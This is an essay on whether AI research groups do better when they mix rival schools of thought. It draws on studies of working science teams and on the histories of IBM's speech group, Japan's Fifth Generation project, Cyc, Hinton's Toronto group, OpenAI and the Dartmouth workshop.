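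Outside review works poorly if developers can choose their reviewers. Reviewers also need access to the system and enough time to test it, and they usually arrive after the team has made its main design choices. By then, the company would have to write off most of its investment to act on a criticism of the whole approach.

Regulation can influence who reviews AI systems, and it applies to every organisation in a country, including those that would never hire a critic. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) calls for developers of the most capable models to have them evaluated by independent outsiders, with some exceptions. Signing the code is voluntary, although the law behind it is binding. But regulators need expertise, and most people who understand the leading systems were trained in the school that built them. A regulator who hires only from that school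 may approve an assumption that a rival would have questioned.

Critics from the builders' own school may be enough for many problems. They understand the system and use the same vocabulary, so they can quickly test a doubt. Connectionists themselves corrected the costly early advice on scaling. Critics from the designers' own profession also identified the fault that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off.

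A critic from a rival school would not have helped there, because the engineers had already identified the danger but lacked the authority to stop the launch. A laboratory worried about an irreversible mistake should therefore decide who can delay a release before it decides which schools to hire from. Once someone has that authority, a rival is most useful for questioning assumptions that the builders and their own critics share, such as what counts as good behaviour in a test.

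## What studies of working research teams have found

The evidence so far has come mainly from simulations and experiments on people who had just met. Other researchers have studied teams doing real work, by sitting in on their meetings or analysing millions of publications. Nearly all of them measured diversity of expertise rather than differences in school of thought.

### A year in four laboratories

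In *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar describes a year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He found that many new ideas arose at the weekly meetings, where one member presented recent work and the others questioned it, so he recorded the meetings and interviewed each presenter before and after.

Dunbar needed the recordings because the scientists remembered little of their own reasoning. In *"On-Line" Inductive Reasoning in Scientific Laboratories* (1997), which covers eight laboratories and more than 50 hours of tape, he reports that they had forgotten key steps only two days later. A week after making a discovery at a meeting, one researcher did not recall that his colleagues had supplied part of the reasoning. Histories of famous teams depend heavily on such memories, so they may give colleagues too little credit.

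Dunbar paid special attention to analogies, in which a scientist uses knowledge of one thing to explain or rethink another. For example, a researcher might use what is known about a clam gene to guess what a similar malaria gene does. Dunbar and his coders counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, four at each laboratory. Forty were between things in the same organism, 57 were between different organisms, and only two drew on anything outside biology. The scientists used those two to explain a point, not to form a hypothesis.

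The researchers also did much of their reasoning together. About 30% of the inferences in the HIV laboratory combined premises from more than one person. When one researcher there drew 11 conclusions from his data, his colleagues narrowed, widened, replaced or rejected seven of them. Dunbar thought these colleagues' overlapping backgrounds and shared goals helped them reason well as a group. By the standards of AI, they would probably count as a single school of thought.

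The members of one of the laboratories had all assumed that a single mechanism draws certain immune cells to a particular organ and makes them start a disease there. Then a researcher found that the cells that attack the heart and the cells that attack the joints had each entered both places. The director pressed him to explain this, and in the discussion that followed the group concluded that one mechanism lets the cells in and another starts the disease. The group discovered its mistake through an experiment, without needing someone from a rival school to point it out.

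Such surprises were common. At four of that laboratory's meetings, members reported 40 results that they had predicted, and 18 of them differed from the prediction. The group had 176 exchanges about those 18 and 23 about the other 22. The scientists tended to ignore a surprise only if it came early in a project and contradicted a minor working assumption. Rivals may therefore add little where experiments are easy to run and a team's results can contradict its assumptions every week. They should matter more for an assumption that may not fail any test until somebody has built the alternative, such as the belief that text is enough to produce general intelligence.

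### The two laboratories with the same problem

The best-known part of Dunbar's research is a comparison of two laboratories, which he described to the journalist Jonah Lehrer for a 2010 article in *Wired*. AkitaOnRails' *Dunbar and Cross Functional Teams* (2010) reprints the passage. Both laboratories found that the proteins they wanted to measure were sticking to a filter. One, which employed biochemists, molecular biologists, geneticists and medical students, solved the problem by discussing it at a meeting. The other, made up of *E. coli* experts, tested one remedy after another for several weeks before finding one that worked.

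Dunbar's own 1995 chapter on the laboratories supports the general pattern. According to the extracts in *how real science labs work* (2014), he observed that scientists with similar backgrounds responded to a problem by adjusting temperatures, concentrations and other settings until something worked. He reasoned that if everyone in a group knows the same things, the group can produce no more analogies than one member alone. He recommended that members have different but overlapping backgrounds.

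The filter story covers only one problem in two laboratories, which may have differed in many other ways. It also reached the public through a journalist who resigned from *The New Yorker* in 2012 after admitting that he had invented quotations in a book. Later versions exaggerate it. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) says the more efficient laboratories included researchers from "unrelated fields", although biochemistry and genetics are closely related. Jeremy Utley's *Why A Junto Works* says the one laboratory without new findings almost never used analogies. But Dunbar counted at least 13 analogies over four meetings in every laboratory. The HIV laboratory used the fewest and was making good progress, while the laboratory that achieved the least that year used 30.

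### Measuring the distance between two researchers

Observing a laboratory for a year gives rich detail about very few teams. Li and Zheng (2025), in *Expertise diversity of teams predicts originality and long-term impact*, went to the other extreme and analysed about 23 million papers and 4 million patents. Their paper revises one from 2022 that they wrote with Dashun Wang. They measure expertise diversity as follows:

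1. For each field, they count how often its papers refer to papers in every other field. Two fields are close if their papers refer to much the same fields.
2. For each author, they count earlier papers in each field. Only authors with at least five earlier papers are included.
3. They calculate the similarity *s* of two authors' records, which runs from 0 to 1 and takes the closeness of the fields into account.
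4. They convert it into a distance, √(2 − 2*s*), and average this over all pairs of authors on the team.

If two authors have each worked in a single field and the similarity of the fields is 0.9, the distance between the two authors is √0.2, or about 0.45. If the fields have nothing in common, the distance is √2, or about 1.41. One team that included dermatologists and computer scientists trained a neural network to recognise skin cancer. Its average distance was 1.00, which put it in the top 2%.

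The measure can detect a difference between schools of thought only if the schools publish in different fields. A logician and a connectionist who had both published only in artificial intelligence would have a distance of zero, however strongly they disagreed.

### More original papers and more citations

To estimate originality, Li and Zheng used a score called disruption. Let *a* be the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only the references. In its usual form,

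disruption = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

If *a* is 60, *b* is 20 and *c* is 20, the score is 0.4. A high score suggests that later researchers treated the paper as a new starting point. Teams with more diverse expertise had higher scores for both papers and patents, across disciplines and decades. But the average scores for papers were all close to zero, so the differences were small in absolute terms.

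Expertise diversity made no significant difference to citations two years after publication. After ten years, papers by the most diverse fifth of teams with five or more authors averaged 31.0 citations, 40.9% more than papers by the least diverse fifth. The gap remained when the researchers excluded self-citations, and it grew over 20 and 30 years for papers from the 1980s. A laboratory that judged a varied team after two years might therefore miss a benefit that appears later.

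But the extra citations came largely from other fields. Within their own field, diverse and uniform teams had about the same number. Suppose five connectionists write a paper that 22 AI papers cite. Three connectionists and two dermatologists write another, which 22 AI papers and 9 medical papers cite. The second paper has 41% more citations, although AI researchers found it no more useful. It may have had a larger audience, since dermatologists are more likely to notice a paper by people they know.

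A team of logicians and connectionists would gain much less this way, because most of its readers would be AI researchers anyway. Li and Zheng also found no consistent benefit in engineering and mathematics, where greater diversity sometimes went with fewer citations. Building an AGI is largely engineering, so the 41% figure is a poor guide to what a mixed team could achieve.

Teams also choose their own members, which makes any correlation between diversity and citations hard to interpret. Someone with a promising idea for diagnosing skin cancer will look for a dermatologist, and a famous researcher will find one more easily. The quality of the idea or the researcher's reputation could explain both the team's diversity and its citations. Li and Zheng compared teams of the same size and repeated the analysis for different periods, but these checks cannot rule out either explanation.

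An exception in their data is the Microsoft team that added shortcut connections to image-recognition networks. The team's average distance was 0.08, in the bottom 5%, yet *Nature* reported in 2025 that the team's paper was the most cited of the twenty-first century.

### A finer measure for computer science

Salatino, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Does Diversity of Expertise Drive Citation Impact?*, analysed over 944,000 papers published between 2005 and 2015, all in computer science. Software assigned each paper to some of about 14,000 research topics, a much finer classification than Li and Zheng's 292 fields for the whole of science. Salatino's team then described each author by the ten most prominent topics in their papers from the previous five years.

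The researchers measured a team's diversity in two ways. The first was the distance between its two least similar authors. For the second, they linked every pair of authors whose similarity exceeded a threshold and counted the separate clusters. A team of three neural-network specialists and two logicians would probably form two clusters. Larger teams tend to score higher on both measures and to receive more citations, so the researchers adjusted for team size, as well as for year of publication and the authors' seniority. More diverse teams still received more citations within five years.

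This comes closer to measuring schools, because the topics are narrow enough to separate logic from neural networks. But topics don't show what a researcher believes, so a critic who publishes mainly about the failings of neural networks could look much like a connectionist. The most successful three-way combination was artificial intelligence, data mining and the internet, whose specialists have little reason to regard one another as rivals.

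The sample also leaves out failures, since Salatino and colleagues included only papers with at least two citations in their first five years. Suppose that uniform teams and varied teams each write 100 papers. Ninety of the uniform teams' papers receive 10 citations each, 60 of the varied teams' papers receive 14 each, and the rest receive none. If the uncited papers are left out, the varied teams average more citations per paper (14 versus 10), but across all the papers they average fewer (8.4 versus 9).

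| | Average for all papers | Average without the uncited papers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform teams | 9.0 | 10 |
| Varied teams | 8.4 | 14 |

The varied teams do worse overall, but appear to do much better when uncited papers are excluded. These figures are invented, and nobody knows whether the real sample has a similar pattern. Every study of this kind also omits projects that never led to a publication.

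Unusual combinations of knowledge seem riskier. Boudreau and Kaushik (2024), in *The Grammar of Diverse Knowledge Combination in Teams*, describe Lee Fleming's study of 17,264 patents. Patents that combined technologies in familiar ways received more citations on average, while the results of unfamiliar combinations varied more. Failures do less harm to a field with many teams than to a laboratory that can afford only one large training run.

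### An experiment with 218 teams

To avoid the problem of teams choosing their own members, Boudreau and Kaushik randomly assigned 872 adults to 218 teams of four. The participants had training in business, computer science, design, engineering, health, humanities, law or science. Each team had three weeks to design a new information technology product, including its technical architecture and a business plan. Senior executives then scored the designs for quality, commercial potential and novelty.

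Moderately diverse teams did best on both quality and novelty. Among designs of similar quality, those from more diverse teams were more novel. The best teams had two members from one relevant field and two from another, such as two engineers and two designers. Their advantage was more than twice that of teams with only one such pair.

Having only one member from a field made no detectable difference. People from fields far from the task, such as law and the humanities, brought no direct benefit, even in pairs. Boudreau and Kaushik think that having two members from the same field helped teams work together, because their shared training let them make sense of a problem quickly and build momentum.

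Their statistical model explained nearly a quarter of the variation in the teams' results, so most of the differences between teams had other causes. The way a team divided into subgroups accounted for 54% of the explained variation, or about 13% of the total, while the breadth of its knowledge accounted for about 6%, or 1.5% of the total.

If the result carries over to schools of thought, a director should hire at least two logicians rather than one logician, one roboticist and one probability specialist. That would also give each dissenter an ally. However, in the pilot-selection experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, a lone dissenter helped a group about as much as a three-way disagreement did. The size of the minority may therefore matter less when a team is choosing between options than when it is building something.

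Pairs may also cause more trouble when one pair's beliefs oppose the other's. Two engineers and two designers can divide a product between them because neither pair thinks the other's work is misguided, but two connectionists and two logicians might form a divided network like the one Weatherall and O'Connor simulated, in which each group mostly copies its own members. The teams in the experiment also worked together for only three weeks, which is too short a time for old decisions to become hard to reopen.

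### What coordination costs

Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler looked for drawbacks to collaboration in projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. In a 2005 paper on 62 projects, they found that those spread over more universities reported fewer good outcomes, while those involving more disciplines reported as many as the rest. In 2007 they examined 491 collaborations and again found that those with more universities produced fewer results. These collaborations also did less to coordinate their work, which statistically explained the shortfall.

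The projects Cummings and Kiesler studied apparently suffered more from distance and separate employers than from differences of discipline. Li and Zheng's data partly support this. Papers from a single institution scored higher on disruption than papers from several, although they received fewer citations. The benefit of diverse expertise was also larger within one institution. Among single-institution teams of five or more authors, the most diverse had 49% more citations after ten years than the least diverse. A company that employs researchers from two schools of thought in one building would avoid much of the difficulty that Cummings and Kiesler found.

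Mixing disciplines did have a drawback in larger groups. In 2013 Cummings, Kiesler and two colleagues compared the output of 549 research groups before their projects began and again five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more, but each extra member added less if the group spanned many disciplines or institutions. The researchers suggested that diversity may work better in small, cohesive units. This is a concern for frontier AI projects, which can involve hundreds of people, but a small group within such a project could still be mixed.

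None of these studies measured how long a team took to agree on a design, so they are only indirect evidence for the objection that rival schools slow a team down. A group of biologists and statisticians needs time to explain methods and divide up tasks, but it can often proceed without settling whose discipline is right. Disagreements about the design of a single system are harder to leave unsettled.

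### People who cross between fields

A team can also gain variety from members who have each worked in several areas. In *Sails and Anchors* (2023), Pierre Pelletier and Kevin Wirtz used the text of biomedical researchers' earlier papers to estimate how varied each researcher's work had been. They called researchers with varied records exploratory and those with narrow ones exploitative, meaning that they make the most of a speciality's existing knowledge.

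Teams with exploratory members combined more distant pieces of knowledge, but they needed a substantial share of specialists to benefit fully. Teams of mostly specialists tended to consolidate existing research, while teams with both kinds of members were more likely to disrupt it. Pelletier and Wirtz suggest that specialists question the exploratory members' ideas and work out which ones are useful. These findings are also correlational and rely on citations and indirect measures of novelty, so they are weaker evidence than the experiment with random assignment.

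This suggests that an AI laboratory should look for people who have worked seriously in two schools. A connectionist who spent years on logic programming could explain each group's ideas to the other and would know which objections each takes seriously. But such a person may have abandoned one of the schools, and would then have less reason to defend it than a colleague who still believes in it.

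### Teams that differ in belief

The closest evidence on differences of belief comes from Wikipedia. In a 2019 study that Li and Zheng cite, Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated editors' political leanings from how much they had contributed to conservative and liberal articles. Groups of editors with a balance of committed members from both sides produced better articles than groups whose members all leaned the same way. The effect was clearest in articles on politics but also appeared in those on social issues and science.

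The researchers also analysed the pages where editors discuss changes. Polarised groups debated longer than groups of moderates, and their debates were more competitive but also more constructive and more focused on substance. Polarised groups also appealed more often to Wikipedia's written policies, such as the requirement to cite reliable sources. These policies are much like the public standards that Longino thought critics need.

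Editors choose which articles to work on, so the study's correlation may not be causal. People who enjoy a well-conducted argument may be more willing to work with opponents and better at writing articles. Wikipedia also makes compromise unusually easy. If two editors disagree about whether a policy succeeded, the article can describe both views, whereas a laboratory with money for only one large training run has to choose a design.

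## AI groups built on a single school

Histories of long projects can show what happens when a group builds on one conviction for ten or twenty years, which statistical studies of teams mostly can't. However, people usually write these histories after they know how the project ended. Five well-known AI groups each committed to a single school. Three changed the field, and most people regard the other two as failures.

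### IBM's speech recognition group

According to Frederick Jelinek's *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), IBM began research on speech in 1972 because it feared running out of customers once people had all the computing power they needed. Somebody suggested that recognising speech would use a great deal more. Jelinek took charge that summer. He and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written doctoral theses on information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels.

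They treated a speaker's words as a message and the sound as a garbled copy of it. The recogniser had to find the most probable words *W* given the sound *A*. By Bayes' rule, these are the words that maximise

P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

The first factor is the probability of that sound if the speaker said those words, and the second is the probability that anyone would say them. The group assumed that a computer should estimate both from examples, without anyone writing down the rules of English. Historians at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science use the slogan "There's no data like more data" to sum up the programme.

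To estimate the second factor, the group predicted each word from the two before it. In *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer* (1987), Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues report that their system could correctly transcribe "Twenty two people are too many to speak to", although "two", "too" and "to" sound the same. But a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word sequences, and even a collection of 100 million words contains less than 0.1% of them. The group therefore blended its counts of three-word sequences with counts of pairs and single words, so that a new sequence still received some probability.

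IBM's managers thought the group would need linguists and lent it three. One of them, Stan Petrick, promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did. Brown and Mercer (2013), in *Twenty Years of Bitext*, recall that another, Fred Damerau, ended a long search that had held the group up. The group needed computer-readable English with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words. It had tried IBM manuals, radio broadcasts in simplified English and children's books that two typists had copied out, but the vocabulary was always too large. Damerau told the group about the US patent office's files on lasers, which yielded about a million and a half suitable words. He was supplying data for the group's own method, which he could do whatever he thought of the method.

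The linguists went back to their department in about 1978. IBM also hired James and Janet Baker, who had built a similar statistical system at Carnegie Mellon University, so the group became more uniform. By 1984 it had a real-time recogniser with a 5,000-word vocabulary that got more than 94% of words right, according to *Real-Time, Isolated-Word, Speech Recognition System for Dictation Transcription* (1984). Three years later Averbuch and colleagues reported error rates of 2.9% with 5,000 words and 5.4% with 20,000. The tests were fairly easy, because speakers had to pause between words and train the recogniser by reading it 100 sentences, and all seven speakers belonged to the group. The 1987 paper had twenty-two authors and came fifteen years after the work began, which gives some idea of the effort involved.

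### The remark about firing linguists

Jelinek is famous for saying that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist, but Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek* lists conflicting versions of the remark. Jelinek himself remembered saying "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up" at a workshop in December 1988, though the workshop's published report does not include the remark. The speech researcher Roger Moore dated it to 1985 and remembered the word "fire". In Jelinek's history of the group, the three linguists return to their old jobs. He said in a 2004 talk, "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists", that the group had not been hostile to linguistics but had struggled to find a way to use it.

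Every version of the remark is poor evidence about hiring. Error rates were falling as the group collected more data and improved its models, so they would have fallen after almost anyone left.

The main weakness of the group's model was that two words of context leave out most of grammar. A linguist could easily have pointed this out, but the group already knew it. The linguist Mark Liberman, writing as myl (2010) in *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics*, recalls that Jelinek's favourite adjective for such models was "moronic". In 1987 the group paid the University of Lancaster to mark the grammar of a large collection of sentences, hoping to learn a better model from them. It had also expected that knowing whether the previous words were nouns or verbs would help, but it did not. The linguists' objection was sound, but neither they nor the group could use it to build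 a better recogniser at the time.

In *Statistical Methods* (2009), Hermann Ney lists the small contribution of phonetics and linguistics among the lessons of 30 years of speech research. Ney was a leading member of the statistical school, and he was judging what linguists had added to systems his own school designed.

In one case, a rival's veto would have done real harm. While Jelinek was on holiday, several members of his group began using the Canadian parliament's proceedings, which exist in both English and French, to develop statistical translation. In March 1988 an anonymous reviewer for a computational linguistics conference dismissed the approach, writing that the field had recognised it as mistaken by 1950 and that "The crude force of computers is not science." The conference still published a paper by the group that year. Statistical methods later dominated machine translation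 until neural networks replaced them in the 2010s.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 the Japanese government started a ten-year project to build a new type of computer for AI. Its research institute, ICOT, stated its founding assumption openly in *Aim of the Project*, which describes "logical inference using knowledgebases" as the core of future computing. In logic programming, people write down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, given a list of parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can find anyone's grandparents without further instructions. ICOT planned to create a language for logic programs and to build machines that could make many deductions at once.

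The planners consulted widely before they made this choice. According to Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, they assembled Japan's leading experts, gathered information from the best researchers worldwide and built a consensus, which he considers the most valuable part of the project. The people who then did the work were less varied. The director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, borrowed about 40 engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, from Japanese companies for three years at a time. They were probably in no position to question the plan. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the eventual staff at around 100 and the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

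ICOT built most of what it had planned. Edward Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe found in 1993 that its machines ran at about the planned speed, 150 million logical inferences per second. But its applications never got beyond demonstrations, and the computer companies lost interest, partly because ICOT had relied on a language outside the mainstream. Shapiro (1992), who had believed in the project's direction, concluded that it had shown logic programming to be practical but not superior, mainly because ICOT had developed applications in an artificial setting, away from people who needed them. Tick (1992) writes in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign researchers praised the vision and saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure. In June 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone, according to a *New York Times* article reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth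 Generation Project in Japan*.

John McCarthy, who pioneered the use of logic in AI, had predicted much of this eight years earlier. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, McCarthy (1984) called building the parallel machines a straightforward engineering task that would very probably succeed. He was more doubtful about the more ambitious goals, some of which depended on discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT, he asked who was working on common sense and was told "no-one".

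McCarthy belonged to the same school as ICOT, though he was outside the project, so ICOT did not need a rival school to find this gap. A connectionist would have raised the more fundamental objection that a machine should learn its knowledge from data, but in 1984 no connectionist could have shown ICOT a working alternative on that scale. The most damaging mistake may have been building special machines for AI, which lost their advantage because ordinary processors improved so fast in the 1980s. A mainstream chip designer was more likely to foresee that than a researcher from any school of AI.

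### Cyc

The Fifth Generation project alarmed American companies, and a group of them formed a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Douglas Lenat began Cyc there in 1984. He believed that AI programs failed mainly because they lacked the everyday knowledge that nobody bothers to write down, such as that people who have died stay dead. His staff wrote such facts one at a time in a logical language. Lenat expected the system to contain enough of them by about the mid-1990s to learn the rest by reading. Researchers who thought a machine should learn from data from the start had no real part in the design.

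Cyc never reached the stage where reading could replace most of the manual work. Yuxi Liu estimates in a 2025 history of Cyc that the project produced about 30 million statements and took some $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Lenat led the work until he died in 2023. His company found some paying customers, but Cyc did not become a general intelligence.

The staff did correct some of their assumptions. They originally wanted a single consistent store of knowledge, but saying that vampires do not exist contradicts saying that Dracula is a vampire. They therefore divided the store into "microtheories", each of which only has to be consistent with itself, so one can describe the real world and another can describe a novel.

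In 1991 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published an article by Lenat and Feigenbaum alongside a long critique by the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. Smith argued that what a statement means depends on who is using it and for what, and that a system with no involvement in the world could not understand the statements it stored. Lenat knew the objection but rejected it, and he continued working on Cyc for another 32 years, so exposure to a rival view was not enough to change his course. Smith might have had more influence as a colleague. An agreement to change course if Cyc could not learn by reading by, say, 1996 might have done more than either the critique or Smith's presence on the team.

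### The Toronto group and ImageNet

Geoffrey Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds long-term work. In 2004 CIFAR agreed to pay for a programme on neural computation under his direction. It cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year, much of it for meetings, and researchers joined by invitation. They included neuroscientists, physicists and psychologists as well as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Despite their different expertise, they mostly shared the conviction that networks with many layers could learn for themselves which features of an image or a sound matter.

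Most researchers in computer vision instead designed the features by hand. They might measure the direction of the edges in each small patch of a picture, then train a fairly simple program on the measurements. The two approaches competed in the 2012 ImageNet contest, which supplied 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories and allowed five guesses for each test picture. Hinton and two of his students trained a network for about six days on two graphics cards made for video games. It missed the right answer on 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next best team.

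The data that made this possible came from Fei-Fei Li, a vision researcher outside Hinton's circle. Her team had built ImageNet by paying online workers to label millions of pictures. Like Damerau at IBM, Li supplied material that a single-school group used to prove its point. The contest also made the result more convincing than another paper from Toronto would have been, because the group's rivals had already accepted its rules.

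Hinton's group had helped to spread its own mistaken belief that deep networks first needed to be trained one layer at a time. The 2012 network was trained without this step. By then, connectionists had found that it was unnecessary if they had enough labelled data and chose the starting weights and the units well.

If Hinton had hired a believer in hand-designed features in 2005, that person could have correctly pointed out every year that other methods recognised pictures better. This objection might well have ended the project. CIFAR's funding was valuable partly because it spared the group from having to win that argument.

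### OpenAI's bet on scale

OpenAI's founders announced the laboratory in December 2015, and its researchers worked on several problems at first. They trained programs to play the video game Dota 2, taught a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube and built models that predicted text. Nearly all of this work belonged to one school, deep learning, and researchers from symbolic AI had little part in it.

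OpenAI's language models then grew about 1,500-fold in two years, from 117 million adjustable values in the first GPT (2018) to 1.5 billion in GPT-2 (2019) and 175 billion in GPT-3 (2020). Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. The laboratory's researchers found that the models made predictably fewer errors as they grew larger, and it moved more people and computing power to text, eventually closing its robotics team. GPT-3 could attempt many tasks after seeing only a few examples, and ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had an estimated 100 million users within about two months.

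OpenAI thus had a period of transient diversity, but among projects rather than schools of thought. Even its best-known split did not produce a new school. Several researchers who had led the work on GPT-3 left and founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because of disagreements over how to develop such systems safely, but they also went on to train large language models.

Rivals did find real faults. In August 2020 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who favours hybrid systems, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a series of tests of GPT-3. In one, a person drinks a glass of cranberry juice with a little grape juice added, and GPT-3 continued the story with the person's death. Marcus and Davis concluded that nobody should trust such a model's output about the world. Later models handled questions like this one, but chatbots kept producing falsehoods in a confident tone, and developers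 spent years working on the problem.

Somebody with Marcus's views could have helped OpenAI test GPT-3 before its release. They would probably also have opposed building it, expecting larger models of the same kind to keep the same flaw. OpenAI could have rejected that advice and still used their criticism in testing.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from such cases in a short essay of March 2019, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computing power had ended up beating methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The general methods he meant were search, in which a program tries many possibilities, and learning.

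Sutton's explanation is that built-in knowledge helps at once and satisfies the researcher who adds it, but its gains level off. A general method may start out worse, yet it keeps improving as computing power becomes cheaper. Suppose a hand-built program scores 60 and stays there, while a learning program scores 40 and gains 5 points with each doubling of computing power. If its developers can afford a doubling every two years, the learning program catches up after eight years. Anyone who chose between them by score after three years would cancel the learning program, even though it would later score higher.

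This gives single-school teams a better defence than the time they save on arguments. On a mixed team, people who want to build in knowledge can point to better results for years, while their colleagues can offer only a forecast. But the same reasoning would have protected Cyc, whose supporters also said the benefits would come once the system was large enough.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, pointing out that people had built a good deal of knowledge into the successful systems too. The designers of image-recognition networks, for instance, built in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture, so the network did not have to learn to recognize it separately in each position. In Brooks's view, human ingenuity had moved from one part of the system to another. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, added that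 learning from scratch works best where data are plentiful or a computer can generate them, as in Go, and that people need to build in more knowledge where data are scarce.

The Fifth Generation project is a hard case for Sutton's lesson. Logical deduction is about as general as a method can be, and ICOT built parallel machines to do more of it. Sutton could reply that people still had to write the facts and rules, which more computing power could not supply. That seems right, but the lesson is harder to apply to a new project than to a finished one. The problem was much less obvious in 1982, when many researchers would have said that ICOT was the group betting on a general method.

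People who accept the lesson also disagree about what it implies today. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton himself expressed doubts about large language models because they imitate human text instead of learning from the results of their own actions. OpenAI's supporters regard the same models as the lesson's best example.

### The selection problem

Hinton and Lenat would have looked fairly similar to an outsider in 2005. Each had pursued an unfashionable idea for about twenty years and had answers to his critics. People now call Hinton a visionary and often call Lenat stubborn, but they formed those judgments after seeing the results.

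Looking only at famous successes also distorts the comparison with mixed teams. Nobody has counted the real numbers, but suppose that 18 of 180 single-school groups succeeded, and 3 of 20 mixed groups did. A history of great successes would describe six times as many single-school groups as mixed ones, even though the mixed groups succeeded more often (15% compared with 10%).

Failed projects are remembered less than successful ones unless they were very large. The Fifth Generation project and Cyc are famous partly for how much they promised. In the 1980s, dozens of companies sold expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from interviews with specialists, and others built computers designed for symbolic AI. Most of those companies disappeared, and hardly anyone mentions them when discussing whether it helps to commit to a single school.

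The sources are themselves biased. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, notes that insiders and developers have written most histories of AI, usually from an American point of view. Jelinek's account of IBM is his acceptance speech for a lifetime award, and Brown and Mercer were reminiscing twenty years after leaving the field. Dunbar found that scientists forgot their colleagues' contributions within a week, so there may have been more useful dissent at IBM than anyone remembered. Some of the verdicts on the Fifth Generation project also come from people sympathetic to it. Tick had worked at ICOT, and Shapiro shared its faith in logic programming.

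These five cases therefore show that a single-school group can succeed, and in some detail how, but not how often such groups succeed or whether mixed groups with the same money would have done better.

### What the groups had in common beforehand

A fairer comparison uses only what an observer could have known before the results came in.

| Group | Period | Main funding | What members could count |
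|---|---|---|---|
| IBM speech group | 1972–1987 | IBM's research budget | Words the recogniser got wrong |
| Fifth Generation | 1982–1992 | About $417 million | Logical inferences per second |
| Cyc | From 1984 | About $200 million | Statements in the store |
| Toronto group | 1987–2012 | University grants and CIFAR | Pictures or sounds the network got wrong |
| OpenAI's language models | 2018–2022 | Donations, then $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 | Errors in predicting text |

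All five groups had a conviction that they could state in a sentence and that ruled out other people's projects. Their leaders stayed for years, and their funders did not insist on an early profit. Each group went ahead despite well-informed critics. An observer could not have used these traits to predict which groups would succeed, because the groups that failed shared them.

The last column is more promising. The IBM and Toronto groups counted mistakes on a task that people outside their school also cared about. IBM's group also invented perplexity, a measure of a task's difficulty that is roughly the number of words a recogniser has to choose between at each point. The measure made it harder for anyone to look good by picking an easy task. IBM's first artificial language had a perplexity of about 7, compared with about 2 for the language in a rival government programme, and its 20,000-word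 test reached 250. ICOT, by contrast, could meet its speed target without making anything customers wanted, and Cyc's store could grow every year even if the system wasn't becoming more capable.

OpenAI falls in between. Only people who already believed in text prediction would have accepted better text prediction as progress towards general intelligence, but OpenAI also reported how well its models translated, did arithmetic and answered questions.

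This pattern may be a coincidence, because with only five cases and known outcomes it is easy to find some feature that separates the successes from the failures. A director can at least check for it at the start of a project by asking whether the team's main measure could get worse even if everyone did the planned work well. That was true of IBM's error rate but hardly of Cyc's count of statements. Someone from a rival school would be well suited to choosing the measure and could do so without joining the team.

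## AI groups that combined schools

In the summer of 1956, researchers with very different ideas about machine intelligence met at Dartmouth College for the workshop that gave AI its name. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought a program that proved theorems in logic by manipulating symbols. Marvin Minsky had built a small learning machine from artificial neurons, though he had since turned to other methods. Ray Solomonoff was working on a mathematical theory of learning. John McCarthy, who had the idea for the workshop, hoped they would spend two months working on AI together and make substantial advances.

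McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled that "there was no real joint work". People who already worked on AI kept to their own approaches, and those who worked mainly on other problems did not take up AI. He blamed much of this on funding, because the Rockefeller Foundation gave half of what he remembered asking for, after most people had made summer plans. In *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006), he thought the main reason was that the participants had their own research agendas and "weren't much deflected from them". Newell and Simon, whom he called the stars of the show, came for only a few days.

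Some ideas did pass between participants. McCarthy admired the way Newell and Simon stored information in lists but disliked their programming language, so he designed his own, Lisp, which AI researchers used for decades. Minsky suggested a geometry program that would try to prove only statements that were true in a diagram, and an IBM researcher had built one by 1959. McCarthy also recommended a way of skipping hopeless lines of play to Alex Bernstein, who was writing a chess program and was unconvinced, although the method later became standard. Nobody at the workshop could settle such disagreements, but the participants didn't need to agree because they all went home to separate projects.

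The Dartmouth workshop therefore brought rival schools together without making them a team. But fifty years later, McCarthy still thought it silly to propose that the field give all its resources either to imitating the nervous system or to the engineering approach he preferred.

### Competing speech systems at Carnegie Mellon

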